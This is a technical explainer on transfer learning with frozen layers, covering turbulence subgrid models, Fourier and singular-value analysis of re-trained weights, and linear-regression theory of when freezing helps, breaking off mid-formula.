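# Transfer learning with frozen layers: adapting a trained network with little data, and what changes in the re-trained weights

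## Freezing layers and re-training the rest

Transfer learning reuses a neural network trained on one body of data as the starting point for a related problem with much less data. In one common version, most layers keep their original weights and only one or a few are re-trained. Practitioners have used it to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of picture, energy forecasts to new buildings and turbulence models to new flows. Re-training so few layers can recover anywhere from a little to nearly all of the accuracy that the network lost on the new data, and there is no complete theory for predicting how much.

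Turbulence modeling is a good example of why transfer learning is useful. A computer simulation of a fluid divides space into a grid and cannot represent eddies smaller than the grid spacing. These eddies still affect the larger motions, so the simulation needs an estimate of their effect, called the subgrid forcing. A neural network can provide this estimate, but its training data come from a second simulation on a much finer grid, which is slow to run, and every new flow would need its own. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 2,000 snapshots of one flow and adapted them to a different flow using 200 snapshots of that flow.

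The base network is trained on the base system, which has plentiful data. Re-training some of its layers on data from the target system, a different system with little data, gives the adapted network. A target-trained network starts from random weights and learns from plentiful target data. It serves as the benchmark because it is roughly the network one could have trained if target data were not scarce.

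### What a layer computes

The tutorial for PyTorch, a machine learning library, defines a neural network as a collection of nested functions whose parameters are weights and biases. Each function is a layer. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds its biases, and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. For example, a layer with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. The inputs 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes zero.

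Networks for images or maps of a fluid are mostly convolutional. Their weights come in small grids called kernels, 5 by 5 in the turbulence network, and the layer slides each kernel over a map, multiplying and summing 25 values at every position. A layer holds many maps side by side, its channels, and has one kernel for every pair of incoming and outgoing channel:

outgoing map = max(0, sum over incoming maps of (kernel ∗ incoming map) + bias)

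where ∗ stands for the sliding operation. The outgoing map is the channel's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. Layer numbers run from the input, so layer 1 receives the raw data. Layers near the input are shallow and layers near the output are deep.

Training starts from random weights. A forward pass computes a prediction, and a loss function, such as the mean squared error, measures how far it is from the right answer. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each weight and bias. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust each weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one run through all the training samples.

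### Failing on new samples and failing on a new distribution

Training lowers the average loss over the samples it uses, but users care about the expected loss over the whole distribution that produced them. The two differ when the network overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its particular samples and so does worse on new samples from the same distribution. Training on more data of the same kind fixes this.

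In an out-of-distribution failure, the new data come from a different distribution than the training data, so a low expected loss on the training distribution does not guarantee a low loss on the new one. Subel and colleagues make the same distinction, using "out-of-sample" for accuracy on independent test data from the training distribution and "out-of-distribution" for accuracy on test data from a different one. Ten times more snapshots of the base flow would improve out-of-sample accuracy but might not improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

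*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to rely on it. Nothing during training penalised that. Training data constrain a network's behaviour only on inputs like those in the data, and many weight settings that give the same outputs on those inputs give different outputs on others.

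The same chapter explains why it is hard to do without labelled target data. If the pictures of cats and dogs stayed the same but all the labels were swapped, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Learning a classifier that works on both distributions is impossible without some assumption about how they relate. Re-training on a small labelled sample supplies part of the missing information. The rest has to come from the base network, on the assumption that the two systems have a lot in common.

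### The procedure

In the turbulence study the steps ran as follows.

1. Train the base network from random weights on the base system: 2,000 snapshots, 100 epochs, mean squared error as the loss.
2. Copy all its weights and biases into a second network of the same shape.
3. Choose the layer or layers to re-train.
4. Freeze the others, so that their weights and biases stay fixed.
5. Minimise the same loss on the target sample (200 snapshots), updating only the chosen layers, until the loss levels off. This took about 50 epochs.

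Subel and colleagues stopped at the plateau partly to avoid overfitting, and found no need to change the learning rate or add layers. Their target network predicts the same quantity as the base network, so every layer has a sensible starting point. A classifier adapted to new categories lacks one for its output layer. *Fine-Tuning*, in Dive into Deep Learning, replaces that layer with a randomly initialized one that has the right number of outputs, and trains it at ten times the learning rate of the copied layers.

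*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) writes the choice in step 3 as a set S of layers. For a network with n layers, the procedure minimises the target loss over the parameters of the layers in S and holds the rest at their base values. S = {2} re-trains only layer 2, S = {n} re-trains only the last layer, and S = {1, …, n} is full fine-tuning, which starts from the base network's weights and can change every layer.

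Re-training only the last layer is the most restrictive of these options because all earlier layers are fixed. Each target input produces the same activations as it did in the base network, and the last layer can only combine them differently. If that layer is linear and the loss is the squared error, this is ordinary linear regression on those activations. *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026) includes a variant that re-trains only the last layer, with 455 trainable parameters, to test whether the features learned from the source data are directly reusable. Re-training an inner layer changes the features, so every later layer receives different inputs. Machine learning practitioners usually re-train the deepest layers, but in the turbulence study the shallowest hidden layer was the best single layer to re-train.

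### Gradients still pass through frozen layers

Layer 2 can still learn when layers 3 to 11, which lie between it and the loss, are frozen. Freezing a layer stops updates to its weights, but gradients still pass through it. The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. To find how a weight in layer 2 affects the loss, it multiplies by the derivatives of layers 11, 10, and so on down to 3, and those derivatives depend on the frozen weights.

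In the PyTorch forum thread *Freezing the updates without freezing the gradients*, a user asked about this arrangement, with a trainable first layer under a frozen network. The answer was that switching off gradients for some parameters doesn't affect the gradients of the others. According to another thread, *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*, the backward pass continues until it reaches the first parameter that needs a gradient. If only layer 2 is trainable, the pass can stop there and skip layer 1.

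Freezing layers saves less computing than one might think, so the case for it in small-data problems rests on accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, point out that frozen early layers still have to run forward to feed the later ones. Their outputs could be stored and reused, but in the paper's example from ResNet-50, a standard image network, the stored activations take up 21.3 times as much space as the original images. Storing outputs would also save almost no computing when layer 2 is re-trained, since only layer 1 comes before it.

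### Why fewer free weights need fewer samples

The turbulence network has 11 layers. It takes two maps describing the flow as input and outputs one map of the subgrid forcing. The nine hidden layers have 64 channels each.

| Layer | Kernels (5 by 5) | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 × 64 | 3,200 |
| 2 to 10, each | 64 × 64 | 102,400 |
| 11 | 64 × 1 | 1,600 |
| Whole network | | 926,400 |

The biases add one parameter per channel, a negligible 641 in total. Re-training one hidden layer makes 11% of the weights trainable, while re-training only the output layer would make less than 0.2% trainable.

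When all 926,400 weights are free and the sample is small, many settings of the weights fit the sample about equally well, and many of those predict badly on other data. Similarly, a ninth-degree polynomial drawn through ten noisy points hits every point but swings wildly between them, and a straight line would have done better. Freezing layers rules out most of the bad settings in advance and preserves what the base network got right. Lee and colleagues imagine a case in which changing the first layer alone would bring the target loss to zero. A few target samples may be enough to find that change, while full fine-tuning may needlessly change the other layers and overfit.

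The number of weights alone can't tell us how many samples are enough. Each snapshot is a grid of 128 by 128 points, so 200 of them contain about 3.3 million values to predict, more than three times the number of weights in the whole network. Neighbouring points in a flow are strongly correlated, so the amount of independent information is far smaller, but nobody can measure it directly. Full fine-tuning is also more constrained than its weight count suggests, because it starts from good weights and usually stops early. Subel and colleagues state that no theoretical framework gives the amount of re-training data needed for a given accuracy.

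Freezing can also limit accuracy. If no setting of the chosen layer gives good predictions on the target system, more target data won't help as long as the other layers stay frozen. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of freezing to the shortage of target data, and expect a larger S to do better once data are plentiful.

### How much of the gap closes

The generalisation gap is the difference in performance on the target system between the base network and the target-trained network. It gives a scale for judging the adapted network:

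fraction closed = (adapted − base) / (target-trained − base)

The base, target-trained and adapted networks are all scored on the same target test data. In an invented example, the base network's predictions correlate with the truth at 0.60, the target-trained network's at 0.90 and the adapted network's at 0.84. The gap between the base and target-trained networks is 0.30, and re-training closed 0.24 of it, or 80%. The same formula works for error measures, where lower is better, because both differences switch sign. A value above 100% means that the adapted network beat the target-trained one, and a negative value means that re-training made the predictions worse.

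The fraction of the gap that re-training closes depends on the metric as well as the network. In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted a network from one simulated ocean flow to others by re-training layer 2. For the lower level of a flow with strong jets, their scores imply that re-training with 2% of the target data closed 89% of the gap in correlation, 87% in root-mean-square error and 95% in the error of the spectrum, which measures the prediction's strength at each spatial scale.

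Those fractions happen to agree fairly well, but in a flow with larger eddies they don't agree at all. At that flow's lower level, the base network already reached a correlation of 0.991, the same as the target-trained network, so there was no gap to close and the fraction is undefined. Yet the base network's root-mean-square error was 0.73, against 0.22 for the target-trained network. Halving every predicted value doesn't change the correlation, so a base network can get the pattern right and the amplitude wrong and still have a near-perfect correlation. A single number can also hide where the gap lies. Subel and colleagues judge their networks by the kinetic energy at each wavenumber (the number of waves that fit across the domain), and the gap is widest at wavenumbers above 10.

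### What to compare it with

A high fraction closed shows that the adapted network is good. Attributing this to freezing, or even to the base network, requires at least three more comparisons, all with the same small target sample.

The first baseline is a network trained from scratch on the same target data, because if it does as well, the base network contributed nothing. For a fair comparison, the new network needs training settings that work for it. In the textbook's hot-dog classifier, plain gradient descent couldn't train a randomly initialised ResNet-50 on 2,000 images in five epochs, so the from-scratch version used a different optimiser setting. It also matters which data the baseline was trained on. The energy-forecasting study has a baseline "trained from scratch" on the source data, so it doesn't show how well a network could do with the target data alone.

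Freezing layers can give lower or higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on the same data, depending on which layers stay frozen. Lee and colleagues adapted an image network to satellite pictures with a different mix of places and dates. Accuracy was 35.5% before any re-training and 38.9% after full fine-tuning. Re-training only the first layer gave 36.0%, almost three points lower than full fine-tuning, while re-training only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, six points higher.

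The cheapest baseline is to rescale the base network's output. Multiply every prediction by one constant c, chosen to minimise the squared error on the target sample:

c = sum of (truth × prediction) / sum of (prediction²)

Multiplying the predictions by a constant has one free parameter, whereas re-training a hidden layer has 102,400. It is the obvious thing to try for the flow with larger eddies, because the pattern was already right and the error was probably in amplitude. It could not have replaced re-training for the flow with jets, where re-training raised the correlation at the lower level from 0.634 to 0.891. Multiplying by a positive constant cannot change a correlation, so the new layer 2 must have altered the pattern of the predictions as well as their size.

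## How changes in the weights are measured

Explaining how the new layer 2 changed the predictions for the flow with jets requires comparing its 102,400 weights with the old ones. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, the preprint of the turbulence study, that looking at the 5 by 5 kernels directly gave them no physical insight. A Fourier transform gave them that insight because it describes each kernel by the spatial scales that it passes or suppresses. The weight matrices of transformers have no spatial layout, so researchers describe them by singular values and singular vectors instead.

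### A kernel as a filter

Any map on a grid is a sum of waves. Each wave has a wavenumber in the x direction and another in the y direction, an amplitude, and a phase, which gives the position of its crests. The Fourier transform, written F below, finds the amplitude and phase of every wave in the map. Sliding a kernel over a single wave produces a wave with the same wavenumbers but a new amplitude and sometimes shifted crests. So one amplitude factor and one shift for each pair of wavenumbers fully describe the kernel's effect.

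Take the one-dimensional kernel [0.1, 0.3, 0.1]. A constant map of ones has wavenumber zero, the largest scale, and the kernel turns every 1 into 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The smallest scale on a grid is a map that alternates between 1 and −1. At each 1 the kernel gives −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1, and at each −1 it gives −0.1. The kernel keeps half the amplitude of the largest scale and a tenth of the smallest, which makes it a low-pass filter. In general, on a grid of N points, the kernel [a, b, a] multiplies the wave with wavenumber k by

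b + 2a cos(2πk/N)

The convolution theorem extends this to any kernel and any map:

F(kernel ∗ map) = F(kernel) × F(map)

The multiplication on the right is separate for each pair of wavenumbers. A map of 128 by 128 points has 16,384 such pairs and the kernel has only 25 weights, so one first places the kernel in a 128 by 128 grid of zeros. The kernel spectrum is the magnitude of F(kernel) at each pair. The theorem is exact if the sliding wraps around at the edges of the map, which suits the turbulence and ocean simulations because their domains are periodic. The mathematical definition of convolution flips the kernel before sliding it. Deep learning libraries usually don't, but the flip changes only the phase of F(kernel), not the spectrum.

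Padding a kernel with zeros adds no information. All 16,384 values in the spectrum come from 25 weights, so the spectrum is a smooth interpolation and neighbouring points in a plot of it are not independent evidence. A single kernel also can't isolate a narrow range of scales. On a 128-point grid, five weights of 0.2 keep 96% of the amplitude at wavenumber 4 and 78% at wavenumber 10, and the amplitude doesn't reach zero until about wavenumber 26. "Low-pass" is therefore only a broad description of such a kernel. Separating scales more finely requires several layers in sequence.

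The spectrum also leaves out the phase. A kernel and its negative have identical spectra, but if both are applied to the same map, their outputs cancel when added. A hidden layer adds 64 filtered maps to produce each output channel, so the spectra of the separate kernels don't determine the spectrum of the sum.

### How the nonlinear function mixes scales

The layer adds the filtered maps and the bias to get h, then replaces negative values in h with zero. Every step up to h is linear, so each wavenumber in h depends only on the same wavenumber in the incoming maps. The replacement step, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), mixes different wavenumbers.

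Applying ReLU is the same as multiplying h by a mask that equals 1 where h is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two maps point by point corresponds to convolving their Fourier transforms. Every wavenumber in the outgoing map therefore draws on all the wavenumbers in h. Subel and colleagues write the spectrum of an activation, up to a constant factor, as

F(outgoing map) = F(mask) ∗ [ sum over incoming maps of F(kernel) × F(incoming map) + F(bias) ]

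F(mask) = sum over grid points (x, y) where h > 0 of exp(−i(kx·x + ky·y))

A grid of four points can show the mixing. If h is 1, 0, −1, 0, a single wave with wavenumber 1, ReLU turns it into 1, 0, 0, 0. The Fourier transform of a single spike has the same size at every wavenumber, so the output contains wavenumbers 0 and 2, which h lacked, as strongly as wavenumber 1.

The bias is a constant, so it adds only to wavenumber zero of h. But it also shifts where h is positive, which means it can affect every scale through the mask. With a bias of 1, the four values become 2, 1, 0, 1. None is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the output contains only wavenumbers 0 and 1.

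A kernel spectrum can be computed from the weights alone, but an activation spectrum also requires data because the ReLU mask depends on the input. The usual procedure is to run the base and adapted networks on the same target inputs, transform each channel's activation, and average the magnitudes over channels and inputs. This average can stay the same even if activations grow in some channels and shrink in others. Subel and colleagues averaged over all 64 channels and estimated the uncertainty from 20 random inputs. They also compared spectra just before and just after ReLU to separate the effect of new filters from that of a new mask, and found that the mask played a significant part in only one of their three pairs of flows.

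### Summarising 4,096 kernels

A hidden layer has 4,096 kernels, too many to inspect, so both fluid studies used k-means clustering to find typical ones. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with a guess at their centres. It assigns each kernel's spectrum to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Because a centre is an average, it may not resemble any actual kernel. Clustering was also of limited use for comparing systems, because in the ocean study the centres were combinations of low-pass, high-pass and Gabor filters (which pass one band of scales with an orientation) whichever flow the network had learned from.

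Darman and colleagues reduced each kernel to its dominant wavenumber, the pair (kx, ky) at which its spectrum is largest. They then sorted the kernels of layer 2 by whether re-training had moved this maximum. If it had not moved, they calculated the amplitude ratio, the height of the maximum after re-training divided by its height before. If it had moved, they compared the radial wavenumber √(kx² + ky²) before and after re-training to see whether the kernel had shifted towards larger or smaller scales.

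Two three-point kernels illustrate both measures.

| | Kernel A | Kernel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights before | [0.1, 0.3, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.3, −0.1] |
| Weights after | [0.2, 0.3, 0.2] | [0.1, 0.3, 0.1] |
| Amplitude at the largest scale | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Amplitude at the smallest scale | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Maximum | stays at the largest scale | moves from the smallest scale to the largest |
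| Height of the maximum | 0.5 → 0.7, a ratio of 1.4 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Frobenius norm of the change | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Kernel A was a low-pass filter before re-training and is a stronger one afterwards. Kernel B has changed from a high-pass filter into a low-pass filter of the same strength, so the height of the maximum alone does not reveal the change. In kernel A, the factor at the smallest scale goes from 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the kernel now turns the crests of those waves into troughs. Even the full spectrum does not show this reversal, because it contains only the factor's absolute value, which is 0.1 both times.

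The dominant wavenumber can jump when the weights have barely changed. The kernel [−0.01, 0.3, −0.01] passes all scales almost equally, with amplitudes of 0.28 at the largest and 0.32 at the smallest. If it becomes [0.01, 0.3, 0.01], those two amplitudes swap and the maximum moves across the entire range, as it does for kernel B, although the change in the weights is ten times smaller. Darman and colleagues note that some kernels have several high peaks, of which their method keeps only the highest, and that the radial wavenumber discards direction. A kernel whose maximum moves from (5, 0) to (0, 5) responds to a different orientation, but its radial wavenumber is 5 in both cases.

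### When amplitudes are comparable

An amplitude ratio means little if changes in other layers can cancel the change it measures, which is often possible in ReLU networks. For example, if we double all the kernels and the bias that feed a channel and halve all the kernels that carry it into the next layer, the network's predictions stay exactly the same, because ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output. After full fine-tuning, a rise in the amplitudes of layer 2 might therefore only offset a fall in layer 3.

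Freezing the neighbouring layers removes this freedom. If layers 1 and 3 keep their weights, nothing can compensate for a rise in layer 2, and an amplitude ratio of 1.4 means that the kernel passes 40% more of that scale. This makes the before-and-after comparison fair for an adapted network with one re-trained layer. A kernel-by-kernel comparison with a target-trained network is still unfair, because that network started from different random weights and its channels can be in a different order and on a different scale. One can still compare the types of filter in the two networks, or the distributions of their dominant wavenumbers.

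A nearly inactive kernel can have a huge ratio after a small change in amplitude, which can distort the average over many kernels. If nine kernels keep their amplitude and a tenth grows from 0.01 to 0.05, the mean ratio is 1.4, the same as if all ten had grown by 40%.

A selection effect could also raise the mean ratio somewhat above 1 by chance. A random change to a kernel is about as likely to lower the amplitude at its old maximum as to raise it. But when the amplitude there falls, another wavenumber may become the maximum, and the kernel is then left out of the mean. The kernels that remain are disproportionately those whose amplitude grew. Adding random changes of the same size as those from re-training to the base network's kernels and recomputing the mean ratio would show how large this effect is.

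### How much each kernel changed

The Frobenius norm measures the total size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. For kernel A, two weights each rise by 0.1, so the norm is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14. Subel and colleagues computed this norm for every kernel after a Fourier transform, ranked the kernels by it, and plotted the spectra of the four that had changed most.

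The Fourier transform does not change this ranking. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squares over all wavenumbers equals the sum of squares of the weights times the number of grid points. For kernel A on a four-point grid, the transform of the change has the values 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0, whose squares add up to 0.08, or four times 0.02. On the 128 by 128 grid, the Fourier-space norm is 128 times the ordinary norm for every kernel, so both norms give the same ranking. Information about scales comes only from the spectra of the top-ranked kernels.

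In the turbulence networks, a few kernels changed much more than the rest, which makes the change practical to interpret. Subel and colleagues attribute this pattern to the large number of spare weights, which lets the network adapt while staying close to its original weights. Still, four kernels out of 4,096 may not account for most of the change. Suppose that four kernels change by 0.5 each and the other 4,092 by only 0.02 each. The small changes then make up 62% of the total squared change. This share is worth reporting along with the most-changed kernels.

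### Singular values of dense matrices

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep most of their weights in dense matrices, where every input feeds every output. The inputs have no spatial order, so a Fourier transform along a row of weights would mean nothing. The singular value decomposition applies to any matrix. It finds a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and a set of perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, … such that

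W vᵢ = σᵢ uᵢ

A weight matrix maps an input along the singular vector vᵢ to an output along the singular vector uᵢ, scaled by the singular value σᵢ. The singular values are listed from largest to smallest. Re-training can change the singular values, the singular vectors, or both.

The simplest measure is the relative weight change, the Frobenius norm of the change divided by that of the old matrix. The relative spectral distance does the same with the singular values alone:

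relative spectral distance = ‖σ(new) − σ(old)‖ / ‖σ(old)‖

where σ(old) and σ(new) are the ordered lists of singular values and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The relative spectral distance can never exceed the relative weight change, and a wide gap between them means that the directions have moved. For example, let a matrix multiply its first input by 3 and its second by 1, and let re-training reverse the two factors. The relative weight change is 89%, but the singular values are 3 and 1 both times, so the relative spectral distance is zero.

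*GRRR* (2026), an analysis of language models before and after post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text), uses two other measures of the spectrum. The first is the cosine between the old and new lists of singular values. It equals 1 whenever the lists are proportional, even if every singular value has doubled. The paper notes that the largest singular values dominate this measure. If the singular values go from 10, 1, 1 to 10, 2, 1, the cosine is still 0.995, although one of them has doubled. The second measure, the maximum relative perturbation, is the largest change in any singular value divided by the largest old one, or 0.1 in this example. Both measures show well whether the strongest part of the spectrum is unchanged, but they can easily miss changes lower down. *GRRR* reports that post-training leaves the spectrum almost unchanged even when the update is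 large, so the directions need to be examined more closely in those models.

One can also decompose the update, which is the new matrix minus the old. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, divide each singular value of the update by the singular value of the old matrix at the same position in the list. A small ratio means the update is too weak to turn the old direction very far. The old direction can still survive a large ratio if the update points the same way, so they also measure the cosine between the two directions.

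The effective rank counts how many directions the update uses. It turns the update's singular values into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and computes

effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

An update with all its strength in one direction has an effective rank of 1, and one with equal strength in four directions has an effective rank of 4. If the strength is split 75% and 25% between two directions, the effective rank is about 1.75. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, a study of networks for satellite images, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) divide the effective rank by the largest possible rank to compare matrices of different sizes.

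### Matching old directions with new ones

The cosine of the angle between a singular vector before and after re-training shows whether the vector has turned. A cosine of 1 means the direction is the same, and 0 means the two vectors are at right angles. Reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, so a cosine of −1 also means that nothing has changed. Yu and colleagues therefore take the absolute value.

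Deciding which old vector to compare with which new one is harder. Pairing vectors by their position in the list can be badly misleading, because re-training can reorder the list without changing any direction. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 2.0 and its second by 1.9, and re-training raises the 1.9 to 2.1. The relative weight change is only 7%, and both directions stay the same. But the second direction is now the strongest, so it moves to first place in the list, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is zero at both positions.

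Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, paired vectors by position in a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion weights and found that the top pairs were nearly at right angles. Yu and colleagues also paired vectors by position, in a range of language and vision models, but found that the top pairs were well aligned. Both results may be right, since the models and training settings differ. But when vectors are paired by position, a low cosine does not by itself show that any direction has turned.

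Comparing whole groups of vectors largely avoids the problem. Turkoglu and colleagues take the top 32 old vectors and the top 32 new ones, add up the squared cosines of all pairs, and divide by 32. They do this for the input and output directions and average the two results to get what they call the Spectral Stability Index. The index is 1 if the two groups span the same space, regardless of the order of the vectors. A swap between positions 32 and 33 lowers the index by only 1/32. Two random groups of 32 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions would score about 0.04. The researcher chooses the group size, and a group that includes every vector always scores 1.

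The satellite study also compared fine-tuning with chance, a comparison needed to interpret the kernel amplitudes. Random updates of the same norm turned the top 32 directions far less than fine-tuning did, so the size of the fine-tuning update did not explain the rotation.

Researchers also ask whether re-training has added directions that the old matrix did not have. This question arises mostly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, define an intruder dimension as a singular vector of the new matrix whose cosine with every old singular vector is below a threshold. They check the ten strongest new vectors and try a range of thresholds. Intruders were common after LoRA and almost absent after full fine-tuning. Intruders also explain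 some very low cosines between old and new vectors at the same position in the list. A new vector that enters at the top pushes all the old ones down a place, so every later pair is mismatched even if each old vector is unchanged.

A new singular vector can count as an intruder even if it is a mixture of old ones. In a square matrix, the old singular vectors span the whole space, so every new vector is some mixture of them. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5, so an equal mixture of just five old vectors already counts, since its cosine with each is 0.45. That mixture might only rearrange the five strongest old directions. *VeFA* (2025) compares the spaces that the singular vectors span rather than the individual vectors, so the five-vector mixture would not count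 as new. However, this definition needs its own cutoff to decide which old singular values are so small that their directions shouldn't count as part of the old space.

Whether an intruder appears depends on both the size of the update and how concentrated it is. If the old matrix's largest singular value is 2, an update with a strength of 5 in a single new direction makes that direction rank first among the new matrix's singular directions. An update spread over 100 new directions with a strength of 0.5 each has the same Frobenius norm of 5, but none of those directions ranks near the top. Xie and Alanwar used the old matrix's singular values to derive the strength at which the first intruder should appear, and could tell fairly reliably which layers of a LoRA-trained model contained one. Full fine-tuning spreads its update so widely that it stays far below this threshold in every layer.

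### From describing a change to explaining an improvement

All these measures compare two sets of weights without using the target loss, so they can't show that a change improved the predictions. A layer may have become more low-pass because the target system required it, or as a side effect of another change that improved the predictions.

Checks of these measures against performance have given mixed results. Yu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the stability of singular vectors and accuracy on the new task. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) counted intruders in models adapted by 11 methods and compared the counts with the difference between test and training loss. Full fine-tuning produced some of the fewest intruders and the largest difference in one language model, but some of the most intruders and the smallest difference in an image model adapted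 to the CIFAR-10 pictures. The intruder count evidently doesn't predict this difference well. The difference measures overfitting to the new data, not the generalisation gap between two systems.

High overlap between a network's original and re-trained directions can mean that it has adapted too little, as two cases in the satellite study also illustrate. A network trained on radar images kept more of its original structure when adapted to optical images of the sea surface, but scored only 40.7 out of 100, against 63.6 for its counterpart trained on optical images. When the optical network was adapted to radar images of deforestation, training changed much of its early and middle layers, and it did as well as the radar network.

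The best way to establish a cause is to intervene on the weights after training. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down only the singular values of the intruder dimensions. The models recovered much of their lost ability on the original training text and lost little on the new task, which is good evidence that the intruder dimensions caused the forgetting. Xie and Alanwar compared interventions of equal norm and found that layers above the predicted threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. However, both experiments explain forgetting rather than the gains on new data, which are the main concern of transfer learning.

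Yu and colleagues replaced singular vectors in a fine-tuned language model with those from before fine-tuning, but kept the new singular values. The model's accuracy on the new task barely changed. When they used random vectors instead, accuracy was much worse. The improvement in that model therefore did not depend on how fine-tuning had rotated the replaced vectors.

The evidence that the changed kernels improve accuracy is less direct. When re-training turned a nearly inactive kernel of layer 2 into a low-pass filter, Subel and colleagues found that the activation changed mainly at wavenumbers up to 20, as expected of such a filter. This connects the weights to the activations, but not to the accuracy. A direct test would copy the base network's values back into the most-changed kernels and re-measure the network's accuracy on the target system. If most of the improvement disappeared, that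 would show those kernels were responsible for it. Restoring them one at a time might be misleading, because the layer adds their outputs and one kernel can partly make up for another.

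## What simple models predict

The benefit of re-training can be calculated exactly for linear regression, but no formula gives it for one layer of a deep network. The linear regression formula shows why freezing can work better than re-training everything, and when re-training makes predictions worse. Two-layer linear networks have a second effect, because gradient descent changes both layers at once.

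### Freezing coefficients in a linear regression

Suppose the output of the target system is a weighted sum of several inputs plus noise of variance s. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The base model has the same form but different coefficients. We fit q of its coefficients to n target samples by least squares and freeze the rest at their base values.

The excess error is the expected squared error on new target data minus s, the part of the error that no model can remove. A frozen coefficient that is wrong by δ adds δ² to the excess error, because its input has variance 1. Let D be the sum of these squares over all frozen coefficients. More target data cannot reduce D.

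The free coefficients add an error of their own, because a finite sample of noisy data doesn't determine them exactly. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, this error is on average the noise variance times q/(n − q − 1). The noise here is larger than s. The mistakes in the frozen coefficients disturb the output in a way that is unrelated to the free inputs, so the fit treats them as extra noise of variance D. Together:

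excess error = D + (s + D) · q / (n − q − 1)

The formula requires n to be at least q + 2. It is a special case of a theorem about regression with transferred coefficients that Dar and Baraniuk proved in *Double Double Descent* (2020).

Take 100 coefficients, s = 1, and squared differences between the base and target coefficients that add up to 1.

| Excess error | n = 150 | n = 901 | n = 1,500 |
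| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free all 100 | 2.04 | 0.125 | 0.07 |
| Free 20 that hold 90% of the difference | 0.27 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Free 20 that hold 10% of the difference | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With 150 samples, freeing the right 20 closes 73% of the generalisation gap. Freeing all 100 leaves D at zero but adds an estimation error of 100/49, which makes the result twice as bad as not re-training. Freeing the wrong 20 is also worse than not re-training.

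So the shift between the two systems has to lie largely in the freed coefficients. At n = 150, the 20 freed coefficients must account for at least 27% of the squared difference to break even. Twenty coefficients picked at random would account for about 20% and give an error of 1.08.

For freezing to help, the data must also be scarce. Once n passes 901, freeing the other 80 coefficients helps too, even though they account for only a tenth of the difference. In general, according to Dar and Baraniuk, freezing t further coefficients is better than freeing them if the squared difference they account for is below t·s/(n − q − t − 1), provided that nothing else in the model is wrong. That threshold is roughly the error added by estimating those t coefficients.

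Re-training the wrong 20 still beat re-training all 100 at n = 150, by 1.19 to 2.04. The comparison with the base model shows that the 20 were not a good set to re-train, but someone who compared them only with full fine-tuning would conclude that they were.

### From coefficients to layers

When inputs are correlated, a freed coefficient can offset some of the error in a frozen one. If a frozen coefficient is wrong by 1 and its input has a correlation of 0.8 with a freed input, the freed coefficient can remove 64% of the squared error, which leaves 0.36. For Gaussian inputs, the formula stays exact if D is the error that no setting of the freed coefficients can remove.

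For a network, it is more useful to define D as the lowest target error reachable by changing layer 2 alone, because re-training that layer may compensate for weights elsewhere that no longer suit the target system. The second term of the formula doesn't carry over to an inner layer, since the output isn't a linear function of that layer's weights.

For a linear last layer on frozen features, both terms have close counterparts. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, a 2025 paper by that title, bounds the error by a term for the flaws in the features plus a term that grows with the noise and the number of features and shrinks with the number of samples. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, solved an extreme case exactly. They trained a deep linear network on unlimited base data, starting from very small weights, and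 its hidden features collapsed onto a single direction. Re-training the last layer could then only multiply the base network's predictions by a constant. With base and target coefficient vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the excess error is

sin²θ + (s + sin²θ) / (n − 2)

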